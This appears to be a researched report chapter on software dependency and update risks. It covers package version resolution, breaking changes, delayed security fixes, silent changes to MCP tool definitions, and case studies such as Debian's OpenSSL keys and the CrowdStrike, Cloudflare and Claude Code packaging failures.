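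The alternative is to prove the requirement for the machine code directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner called Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties "in the compiled code" of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover small test programs that developers had already written to fuzz those libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for each compiled program.

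Because these proofs are about machine code, a miscompilation cannot invalidate them. If the compiler had introduced a memory error that a permitted input could trigger, the proof could not have succeeded. People still have to trust the proof checker, the model of the processor and operating system, and the statement of what was proved. OpenNET notes that the proofs leave out threads, dynamic linking (loading a library from a separate file when the program starts) and hardware faults. The guarantee against crashes also does not ensure correct output, so a miscompiled photo editor that returned the wrong pixels and exited normally would still satisfy it.

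A proof about one binary also doesn't carry over to another binary built from the same source. The project's binaries are for RISC-V and use musl, a small C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with the GNU C Library. Those users benefit from any bugs the project fixed in the source, but they run different machine code and still have to trust their compiler.

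Leip's employer, the security firm Zellic, is working with a partner, V12, on equivalent proofs for x86. In October 2026 they published what they believe to be the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that includes the GNU C Library. Such programs are much harder to reason about than RISC-V programs with musl, because they typically execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching the programmer's own code. The GNU string-comparison routine has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in musl's. The proof assumes one processor model and does not rule out a crash during startup.

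## Dependencies, version promises and delayed fixes

A proof about a library covers one version, but the package manager may choose a different version the next time someone builds a program that uses the library. Even when it follows its rules exactly, the package manager can install a version that breaks the program, or keep installing one with a vulnerability that the library's maintainers have already fixed.

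### How a package manager chooses versions

A manifest is the file where a developer lists packages and their acceptable versions. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes the notation used by npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. The constraint `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, and `~2.1.0` any version from 2.1.0 up to but not including 2.2.0. Constraints that accept a range like this are called floating. Developers call it pinning when the manifest gives a plain `1.3.0`, which accepts only that version.

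Here is a small example with invented names:

```
app     needs  reader ^1.2.0  and  writer ~2.1.0
reader  needs  codec  ^1.4.0
writer  needs  codec  ^1.3.0
```

The package manager picks the newest acceptable versions of `reader` and `writer` and reads their manifests, which both list `codec` as a dependency. `codec` is a transitive dependency of `app`, meaning that `app` uses it only because another package requires it. If the newest releases of `codec` are 1.5.2 and 2.0.0, one copy of 1.5.2 satisfies both constraints. The package manager then repeats the process for the packages `codec` needs, and for their dependencies, until none are missing.

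Now suppose `writer` pins `codec` to 1.3.0. No single version works for both packages, so npm installs two copies. Most other package managers can install only one version and may not find one that works for both.

If the maintainers of `codec` release 1.5.3 tomorrow, the same manifest will produce a different program. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every installed package, including transitive dependencies. Later builds use the same versions until a developer regenerates the file. In npm, however, a lockfile works only for the top-level application, so the maintainers of a library can't pass theirs on to its users.

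### How many packages arrive

*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) calculates the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies for 50 popular projects from each of ten package ecosystems. The mean ratio was 24.70 for Maven (the main Java ecosystem), 4.32 for npm, 0.97 for Cargo (Rust) and 0.32 for CocoaPods (used by Apple developers). Arafat concludes that npm's reputation for the deepest dependency trees is undeserved.

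The means exaggerate the contrast. The median ratio was 4.00 for Maven and 0.96 for npm, so a minority of very large projects pull the averages up. Still, 28% of the Maven projects exceeded a ratio of ten. The npm counts also include packages needed only during development, while the Maven counts cover those needed to compile and run the program. This gives the npm ratios a larger denominator, the number of direct dependencies. The average installed set was about the same size in both, at 80.3 packages for Maven and 83.7 for npm.

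Popular packages are also a poor guide to how many dependencies a finished application has, because an application takes in the dependencies of every package it uses. Among the GitHub repositories that He and colleagues studied, the median project declared 11 npm packages for production use and had 150 transitive dependencies. Including development tools, the medians were 23 and 848.

### What a version number promises

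Under semantic versioning, a version number has three parts, as in 2.10.0. Maintainers raise the first (major) number when a release may break existing code, the second (minor) when it adds features without breaking existing code, and the third (patch) when it only fixes bugs. If all maintainers followed these rules, a constraint such as `^1.2.0` would bring in fixes without breaking programs.

Nothing enforces the convention, and maintainers often break it. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 97 studies. One found breaking changes in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases in Maven. Another found them in about 20% of all non-major Maven releases, with the share falling from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

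Most of these breaks affect few users, because other libraries never call 87% of the average Maven library's public methods. A study of actual updates gives a better measure of the risk. Updating a dependency to the next version broke the project that used it in 4.35% of cases, and updating to the latest version broke it in 11.58%. These figures count only source code that no longer compiles, not changes in what the code does when it runs.

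Such behavioural changes may be the larger problem. Of 1,519 breaking changes collected from npm, 68.1% changed behaviour. The review gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its maintainers changed the default value of one parameter, and a model's accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82 with no change to the user's code and no error message, but a similar change could also lower accuracy.

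Many of these violations are disagreements about what the interface includes. Jsoup, a Java library for handling web pages, changed how one of its methods escapes special characters in its output. The method kept its name and signature, but tests that expected the old output failed. Escaping can also matter for security, because it stops a browser from treating text as code. Maintainers may see such a change as an internal improvement, while users who relied on the old output see a broken promise. Even a bug fix can break programs that depend on the bug (a later section covers the general rule, Hyrum's law).

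Marking parts of a library as internal helps only a little. About 4.8% of Maven clients use such parts anyway, and 20.6% of their updates break. Maintainers also have trouble telling which methods people use, which may be why popular methods break about as often as unpopular ones. Maintainers and users attach different meanings to the same version number, and no document settles who is right. A similar semantic mismatch arose between C programmers and compiler writers.

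Tools for Elm and Rust automatically compare the types that two versions of a package export and determine which part of the version number should increase. They would catch a deleted function but not the changes to scikit-learn's default or Jsoup's escaping, because neither altered a type.

### Two hundred small risks

Suppose a program has 200 dependencies, and each has an independent 1% chance of a breaking update this month. The chance that none of them breaks is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one break is

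1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The expected number of breaks is two.

Real dependencies do not break independently. One team may maintain ten of them and release them together, or ten may rely on the same underlying package. If the 200 fall into 20 groups of ten, and the members of each group always break together, the chance of any break this month drops to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The expected number of breaks is still two, because any month with a break now has at least ten. If all 200 always broke together, the chance of any break would be 1%.

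Correlation therefore gives a single program more months without trouble but makes the bad months worse. The effect is more serious across many programs. If 1,000 programs each have an independent 1% chance of breaking in a given month, about ten break in a typical month, and their users can probably switch to something else. If the risk comes instead from one package that all 1,000 share, nothing breaks in 99 months out of 100 on average, but in the remaining month all 1,000 break, including the alternatives users would have switched to.

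Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, estimated how concentrated this dependence is in PyPI, the Python registry. They mapped 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies, and gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10 based on its recent activity. The modelled impact of a package p is

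E(p) = Δm(p) × N(p)

where Δm(p) is the change in its score and N(p) is the number of packages that depend on it directly or transitively, counting p itself. They raised every score to 10 in one scenario and cut every score to 0 in another. In each, the same 730 packages, 0.10% of the registry, accounted for just over 80% of the total impact. By their count, 311 of the 730 have a single maintainer.

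The scenarios are deliberately extreme and aren't predictions. The model gives a package ten steps away the same weight as a direct dependency, and it scores activity over only 90 days, so a small, finished library that needs no changes looks neglected. But the concentration comes largely from N(p), which is a property of the network. A mistake by one of a few hundred teams can reach a large part of the Python ecosystem.

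### When a package disappears

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 of his packages from npm after the registry gave the name of one of them, kik, to a company called Kik. The removed packages included left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. Babel, a widely used tool for translating newer JavaScript into older JavaScript, depended on left-pad through other packages. Installations began to fail for thousands of projects, many of whose developers had never heard of left-pad. npm restored the package within hours.

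Koçulu removed the packages deliberately, but his dispute was with npm and the company, not with the people whose builds failed. The case therefore counts as a bad decision, which Avižienis and colleagues distinguish from malice. Some would say the bad decision was npm's, because it let one person withdraw code that so many others needed.

The loss of availability was limited. Programs already running had their copy of left-pad and kept working, but developers could not build and release new versions, so a team that needed to ship an urgent security fix that afternoon might have had to wait. A lockfile alone would not have helped, because it only records which version to download, and that version was no longer available. A company that kept its own copies of its dependencies would have been safe.

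npm now lets maintainers withdraw a release freely only for a short time. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, give the window as 72 hours. Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates, added an option in 2019 to wait a few days before adopting a release, so that a withdrawal in that window would not break the build. A package can also fail without disappearing, if its maintainers publish a faulty release, which is the subject of the next section.

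### When a fix arrives late

Developers who have been through a few broken builds may stop updating their dependencies, which avoids bad updates but also means they miss fixes. In 2017, attackers stole data on more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a vulnerability in Apache Struts, an open-source Java library. A patch had been available for over two months, but Equifax had not installed it.

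*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) measures how often Java projects pin outdated dependencies. It counts a pin as stale if a newer version with the same major number was already available when the project published its own release. The study used a May 2023 snapshot to examine 244,819 projects that depend directly on one of the 500 most popular Maven libraries. At least one pin was stale in 148,811 of these projects (61%). The median stale version was 370 days and seven releases behind.

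They then compared the known vulnerabilities before and after each of the 46,365 distinct upgrades that would have removed a stale pin. The upgrade made no difference in 87.2% of cases, reduced the number of vulnerabilities in 9.9% and increased it in 2.9%. Researchers have had longer to find flaws in the older versions, which probably makes the newer ones look safer by comparison, although using an old snapshot left about a year and a half for flaws in both to be found.

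*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan et al., 2026) tracks 832 publicly catalogued Maven vulnerabilities from the first fix to its adoption by other projects. In about 82% of the cases where all the dates could be established, maintainers released the fix before the US National Vulnerability Database listed the vulnerability. In the rest, the vulnerability was public for days or months before a fix was available. Although fixes were usually available before the listing, 85.3% of the 1,677 observed adoptions came after it.

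Fear of breakage explains some of this delay, and the fear is reasonable. Vikram and colleagues built a prototype that tests an upgrade by running the test suites of other projects that use the same library. They could test 1,308 of the upgrades that would have removed vulnerabilities. In 458 of these (35%), at least one project had a test that passed on the old version and failed on the new one. All were minor or patch upgrades, which semantic versioning says are safe. An earlier survey that Tanaka and colleagues cite also found that breaking changes were among developers' main worries about automated updates.

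But inattention seems to matter at least as much as fear that an update is unsafe. Hasan and colleagues examined the requests and issue reports linked to the adoptions, and only 7.0% of a sample mentioned the vulnerability. In the two most common patterns, developers opened the request a median of 105 and 57.5 days after the public listing, then made the change a median of 0 and 6 days later. If developers had mainly been worried about whether the update was safe, they would probably have taken longer to make the change after opening the request. Some may still have put off opening the request out of fear.

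In 361 of the 832 cases, maintainers gave no public sign that the fix concerned security. Disclosure guidelines recommend this so that attackers don't learn of the flaw from the fix, but it makes the problem worse because users see an ordinary release and have no reason to hurry to install it.

Even an installed fix may not take effect. Java compilers copy certain constants from a library into the program that uses it. Chen and colleagues explain that the program keeps the old value, with no error, if the user installs a corrected library without recompiling the program.

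### Pinning or automatic updates

Maintainers who pin every dependency control when their project's code changes, but they must update the pinned version to get each fix. With floating constraints, the project receives fixes automatically, along with the release's other changes. npm uses floating constraints by default, while Maven uses pinned versions. Vikram and colleagues attribute this difference partly to Java maintainers' record of breaking changes.

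He and colleagues simulated the choice for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. They reconstructed each project's dependencies at five points over a year, once with its real constraints and once with all its direct dependencies pinned and nobody updating them. These are the averages per project:

| Measure | Real constraints | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
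| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Floating constraints left in the whole tree | 432.35 | 427.83 |

As expected, pinning led to more vulnerabilities, about a quarter more on average, but it gave surprisingly little control over versions. A project can pin only the packages it lists directly, and the hundreds below them continue to float. In dependency trees of more than about 498 packages, pinning even increased the number of floating constraints, because pinned versions conflict more often. npm then installs extra copies, each with its own dependencies. About 26% of the GitHub repositories had trees that large.

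The simulation is unfavourable to pinning, because a careful team would update its pins during the year. It also used the number of automatic updates to estimate breakage, without checking whether any update broke anything. It still shows convincingly that pinning direct dependencies is a weak way to keep the code in a large npm program from changing. He et al. recommend that applications instead keep a lockfile with their source code, as 44.21% of the repositories did.

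A lockfile still needs someone to refresh it, and bots can do much of that work. In the Maven study by Hasan and colleagues, projects that had set up Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, to routinely propose new versions adopted fixes a median of 10.4 days after release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Some of this difference may reflect the teams, since those that set up a bot are probably more attentive anyway. Only 8.5% of the adoptions came from projects with this setting, and both medians exclude projects that never adopted the fix.

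Bots can propose an update but can't determine whether it is safe, so developers rely on their tests, which offer only modest protection. In one Java experiment that Chen and colleagues review, projects' tests caught 47% of the faults planted in direct dependencies and 35% of those planted in transitive ones.

Many teams have recently started to delay automated dependency updates. Since July 2025, Dependabot has offered a cooldown, a waiting period before it proposes a new release. Tanaka and colleagues found 135 early adopters among popular GitHub repositories, and security was a reason in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose motive they could establish. The usual delay was seven days. The wait is meant to give people time to notice a malicious release before it spreads, and a week would also be long enough for them to find some innocent mistakes. *YUL* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out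 that waiting also keeps projects on old versions for longer.

GitHub presents the feature as compatible with a quick response to critical security patches. But a bot can speed up a patch only if the patch is identified as a security fix, and many aren't until the public listing. The cooldown delays those fixes by a week. For a project that would not otherwise have used a bot, that delay is small compared with the median of 110.6 days, but it matters more for a project that already updated daily.

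### Tools that can change without a new version

All of this assumes that the code a program uses has a version number, but tool definitions in the fast-growing Model Context Protocol (MCP) ecosystem don't have one. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets applications built on language models use outside tools, such as a database or a calendar. A server offers the tools, each with a definition that describes what it does. The application passes these descriptions to the model, which uses them to decide which tool to call, so a change in the wording can change what the model does.

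*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. An operator can rewrite a tool's description or behaviour without publishing a new version, and the registry will not show the change.

The census could measure only changes in what the registry records, namely a server's general description, packages and network addresses. At least one of these had changed in 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version. Kraishan counts 40.6% as having changed silently, that is, the identifiers stayed the same while their meaning or destination changed. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because any edit to a description counts, even a corrected typo, and 36.4% of the servers had such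 an edit.

The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations. But the protocol does not notify existing users of the move, and neither they nor the registry can tell a migration from a takeover. A user's queries, and perhaps their credentials, may start going to a machine they never agreed to trust.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's automatic scanner. The scanner was right in only 56% of the cases he checked by hand, and the link may simply reflect careless operators who both make silent changes and neglect security.

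Kraishan recommends that the registry assign versions to tool definitions and treat a change of host as a breaking release that needs the user's consent. Until then, applications can record a server's host and a cryptographic fingerprint of its package at installation, and warn the user if either changes. This works well for a server that runs on the user's own machine. For a remote server, it would detect a change of host but not changes the operator makes to the tools at the same address.

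## Authentic releases and updates with wrong contents

A project that pins a package and checks its cryptographic fingerprint will install exactly the file the maintainer published, including any mistakes. Update systems usually check who sent a file and whether it changed on the way. Users also need to know whether the file works as intended, but few can check that, so they treat the sender's identity as evidence that the contents are right.

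Publishers usually prove their identity with a digital signature. The publisher computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Verification fails if somebody changes even one byte after signing, but it succeeds if the publisher signs a defective file. Relying on the sender is often sensible, because a maintainer who has published a hundred good releases will probably publish another, but it can also lead people to skip checks they would apply to a stranger's file.

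### Debian's predictable keys

The Linux distribution Debian packages other people's software for its users, including OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. In April 2006, a Debian user reported warnings from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. OpenSSL's random number generator was reading memory that nothing had yet written to, which is normally a sign of a bug (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*).

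OpenSSL's developers had done this on purpose. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that the generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data and computes its output from the pool with a hash function. The function RAND_add mixes new data into the pool, such as bytes from the operating system's own random source. RAND_bytes produces the output, but first it mixes in whatever the caller's buffer happens to contain. The developers reasoned that these leftovers could do no harm and might add a little unpredictability. Both functions mixed data in with the same line:

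```c
MD_Update(&m, buf, j);
```

The line was dispensable in RAND_bytes, and OpenSSL's PURIFY build option left it out for people using memory checkers. In RAND_add, however, it was the only way for seed data to enter the pool. Valgrind could flag the line in both functions, because callers sometimes gave RAND_add a partly filled buffer.

Kurt Roeckx, the Debian packager, asked OpenSSL's development mailing list about removing both lines and said he had no idea what effect this would have on the generator. Ulf Möller replied from an OpenSSL address: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another participant said that the PURIFY option already silenced the warnings. Roeckx removed both lines, and Debian dates the resulting fault to September 2006.

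From then on, RAND_add discarded the seed data but still raised the generator's estimate of how much unpredictability it had collected. RAND_bytes is supposed to return an error when that estimate is too low, but the false estimate prevented the error. RAND_bytes also mixes in the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program, and this was the only input left that was even slightly unpredictable.

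Process numbers on these systems went up to 32,767, so the generator had at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 starting points, or 15 bits of unpredictability. Cox puts the number of possible SSH keys at 32,767 for each type and size. (SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote machine.) An attacker could generate the whole list in advance and try each key on a server. At 100 guesses a second, this takes at most

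32,768 ÷ 100 ≈ 328 seconds

or about five and a half minutes, and half that on average. With 128 unpredictable bits, the same search would take around 10²⁹ years.

Ordinary tests of randomness would not have revealed the fault. The output of any one process still looked random, and repeats appeared only when two processes had the same number. Linux assigns process numbers in order, so a tester on one computer could generate thousands of keys without seeing a repeat. Repeats come sooner among keys from many computers. If process numbers were evenly spread, 214 such keys of the same type and size would more likely than not include a duplicate. Cox thinks mixing in the process number helped hide the fault, because without it the generator would have been completely deterministic and somebody would probably have noticed much earlier. Readers of his post reported that Luciano Bello discovered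 the fault by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008), a member of the OpenSSL team, blamed distributors who patch software themselves instead of sending their changes to its developers. He wrote that the team would have laughed at this patch and then explained why it was a terrible idea. His advice was to "never fix a bug you don't understand".

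The advice is good, but Roeckx knew he didn't understand the code and had asked. Edge points out that OpenSSL's website described the list as the place to discuss the library's development. The address Laurie said Roeckx should have used appeared nowhere in the documentation. Roeckx had not made clear that he planned to change Debian's package, and Möller may have meant only a temporary change for debugging, a reading Cox accepted when a reader suggested it. Cox concludes that a reply on a mailing list is no substitute for reviewing the actual patch, which seems the more useful lesson. A reviewer comparing the file before and after the change would have been much more likely to notice that one of the lines was in RAND_add.

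Installing a corrected package did not repair keys that people had already made. Users had also copied their public keys to servers running other systems, so machines that had never run Debian's version of OpenSSL accepted weak keys too. Debian and Ubuntu, a distribution based on it, released SSH packages with a list of weak keys to refuse. Edge notes that the corrected code was in a public repository five or six days before the security advisory. This was bad timing, although nobody had reported an exploit when he wrote.

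### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 also began with an authentic file. The company's Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Between sensor releases, the company sends out files of detection patterns to respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes how the sensor guards against forged files. The sensor connects only to a server with an expected certificate and downloads each file with its SHA-256 hash. It checks the file against the hash on arrival and again before loading it. On 19 July, these checks found nothing wrong because the file came from CrowdStrike and arrived unaltered.

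The fault dated from February, when a new version of the sensor added a type of pattern for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs can use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definitions file, which specified 21 input fields for patterns of this type, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20.

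The mismatch did no damage for months. Each pattern sets a condition for each field, and the tests and the first released patterns all used a wildcard for the last one, field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July the company released two more patterns, one of which had a non-wildcard condition for field 21. The company's validator approved both because it checked them against the definitions file, which specified 21 inputs.

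On customers' machines, the sensor then looked for a twenty-first entry in an array of 20. This is a simplified version of the machine code in the company's analysis:

```c
struct text *s = inputs[20];   /* valid positions are 0 to 19 */
if (s != NULL)
    length = s->length;
```

The memory just after the array held a value that passed the test because it was not null, but it was not a valid address, so reading from it caused a fault. Such a fault ends an ordinary program, but in the kernel it stops Windows. The driver loads early in startup, so a computer could crash again each time it restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than eight million Windows systems were caught in reboot loops.

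According to CrowdStrike's full analysis of the Channel File 291 failure, the update followed the written definition and the sensor's code did not. The *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) makes the update sound malformed, because it describes the sensor as expecting 20 fields and the update as providing 21. The company fixed the mismatch by making the code supply 21 inputs.

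Outside certification didn't cover the file either. Each new version of the sensor goes through Microsoft's hardware laboratory tests with the pattern files current at the time, but files released later reach the same kernel driver without going through those tests. These files can crash a computer just as code can, because they select which memory the driver reads, although CrowdStrike stresses that they are configuration data and contain no code.

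The company and outside reviewers concluded that an attacker could not use the bug to take control of a machine. The outage still counts as a security failure under the impact-based definition.

### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits it uses for scoring. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new bots.

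Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions made at 11:05 UTC. The change was meant to improve security by letting the database limit access for individual users. The program that built the feature file ran a query to list the columns of a table, without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, only the columns in a database called `default` were visible to the program's account. Afterwards, those of the underlying tables in another database, `r0`, were also visible, so the query returned duplicates and the feature file grew.

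The bot module reserved memory for features in advance and limited their number to 200. The model normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare's published figures don't fully explain this, since doubling 60 gives only 120 and the company says that the number of rows more than doubled without giving an exact count.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, and the two versions failed differently. The new proxy checked the limit and generated an error, but the surrounding code didn't handle the error and stopped, so visitors received an error page. The old proxy kept running but couldn't calculate scores, so it gave every request a zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked human visitors too, while customers who didn't use it noticed nothing.

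The old proxy's failure did less damage that day. Cloudflare reduced the impact at 13:05 by having two services bypass the new proxy and fall back to an earlier version. But a false score of zero looks like any other score, so the failure is harder to notice. It could have been worse if the proxy had defaulted to a score that meant "human" for every request, because bots would have passed through the filter with no error to alert anyone.

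A safer design would reject an oversized file, alert an engineer and keep using the previous file, because a feature file that is ten minutes old is nearly as good as a new one. Cloudflare's engineers did much the same by hand to end the main outage. They stopped the automatic updates at 14:24 and sent out an older file. Traffic was largely normal by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

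Cloudflare's engineers took so long partly because the outage at first looked to them like a very large denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a network with traffic. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Good and bad files therefore alternated, and the network recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence.

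Cloudflare's login service, Access, stopped accepting most new logins, but none of the failed attempts let a user into a protected application. This preserved confidentiality but reduced availability. Some of Cloudflare's customers gave up protection to stay online. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Aaron Turner of IANS Research, who estimated that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare and its filtering for about eight hours. Some of their developers may have been careless about common attacks because Cloudflare normally blocked them. Turner described what attackers could have done and did not identify a break-in, though one company he was working with was still sorting through a huge increase in its logs.

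### Source code in a Claude Code release

Claude Code is a programming assistant from Anthropic that developers install from npm. Companies often publish JavaScript programs in a compressed form that is hard to read. A source map is a file that links the compressed program to the original source so that developers can trace errors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map by mistake, and that the security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered it on 31 March 2026.

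The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the full source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). People copied the code to GitHub within hours. The leak evidently required two mistakes, because the source map would have been much less useful if outsiders could not have downloaded the archive.

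Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this was a packaging problem caused by human error, "not a security breach", and that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that the company had accidentally made close to 3,000 other files public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model.

The statement is accurate if a breach means that somebody broke in. The impact-based definition depends instead on whether a system lost confidentiality it was meant to keep. Anthropic had deliberately kept the readable source out of the package, and it promised measures to prevent another leak, so it evidently meant the code to stay private. The leak therefore counts as a non-adversarial security failure, though a milder one than Debian's. The company's distinction helps customers who want to know whether their own data is safe, but it is a poor reason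 not to treat packaging as a security matter.

This loss was also permanent, because Anthropic could withdraw the release but not the copies already made. By contrast, Debian's users could replace their keys, and CrowdStrike had about 99% of its Windows sensors back online within ten days.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within about a week in November 2026. Several of these appeared to come from routine updates or security patches, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

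The NSA's internal network for classified communication was disrupted for three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The disruption followed a public alert about vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI tools had helped to find the vulnerabilities, and the alert led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". The NSA itself reported a temporary degradation "during scheduled routine maintenance".

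Both accounts may be true, since the agency could have installed the patches during scheduled maintenance, but neither shows that it hurried. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe companies and institutions in general as racing to patch flaws before attackers can exploit them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials and others warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Haste is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the NSA's outage. It is also unclear whether the patches were faulty or the systems failed to restart for some other reason.

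Much more is known about the Microsoft 365 outage, which affected email and other workplace tools in 74 countries. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July update to the company's network gateway servers that passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months. Under heavy load, the update caused parts of a Windows process to wait for one another to release a shared resource, which used up the server's processor time and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had concentrated on less powerful machines with fewer cores.

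In November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, moved to the gateway that also carried email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service at the time, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as within normal operating limits, so the servers should have coped, but they all ran the same defective update. When one stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy server, which then ran into the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

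Microsoft hadn't explained what the July update was for when the Associated Press asked, so this is not a clear case of a security patch causing an outage. It does show that updating can cause harm, as the NSA's outage apparently does, though the Equifax breach showed that not updating can too.

### Which defences would have helped

Signatures are one of several ways to establish where software came from. A provenance record is a statement, usually signed, of which source code and build process produced a file. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the same source with the same tools and get a byte-for-byte identical file. If an independent rebuild differs, something other than the source, such as a compromised build machine, must have affected the published file.

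Judging from the published accounts, these defences would have done little to prevent the five best-documented failures. Staged rollout, in which a publisher sends an update to a few machines before the rest, would have done better, and a suitable test of the contents better still:

| Failure | Signature, provenance record or reproducible build | Staged rollout | A check that would probably have worked |
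|---|---|---|---|
| Debian OpenSSL | No | No | Test that different seeds produce different output |
| CrowdStrike | No | Yes, for most machines | Run each new file in the real sensor before release |
| Cloudflare | No | Probably, if applied to the feature file | Reject an oversized file and keep the previous one |
| Claude Code | No | No | Compare the package's contents with a list of permitted files |
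| Microsoft 365 | No | No | Run load tests on the newer hardware too |

A signature on Debian's package would have been valid, and rebuilding the package from Debian's source would have produced the same weak random number generator. Rebuilding CrowdStrike's sensor would have reproduced the missing field. Outsiders could have checked a reproducible build of Claude Code only if Anthropic had published the source code, which it was trying to keep private.

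Provenance records might still have helped with review and repair. Laurie wanted to link to Debian's patch but could not find the repository that contained it. Every distribution that had copied the package from Debian needed the fix, and Edge thought it might be difficult to list all the distributions based on Debian. A record of which source and patches went into each package would have made the patch and the affected distributions easier to find. These defences also stop attackers from substituting their own files, and none of the five cases is a reason to do without them.

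How well staged rollout works depends on how quickly and how visibly an update fails. Suppose that a defect crashes each machine with probability p per day, independently of the others. A first stage of n machines, watched for a day, will show at least one crash with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a defect, a stage of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a stage of 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. Even a small first stage would have revealed the defect in CrowdStrike's file, because a sensor that received the file would crash at the next notification about a named pipe. CrowdStrike has since started to release pattern files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

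The formula does not fit Debian's case, because the machines never crashed. It also does not fit Microsoft's outage, because the failures there were not independent. No server failed until traffic was high and capacity low, and then most of them failed together. A longer first stage might have made no difference unless it included a day with those conditions. By the time of the outage, the update was also too old for Microsoft's usual methods of reversing a change to work quickly, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

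Cloudflare rolled out the database permissions in stages, but each bad version of the file that depended on them still went to the whole network within minutes. Holding every new file on a few machines for one five-minute cycle would probably have caught the problem, since an automated test detected it three minutes after the first customer errors. The delay would have been a modest drawback, although Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both have good reason to send these files quickly, because the other machines lack protection against a new attack while they wait.

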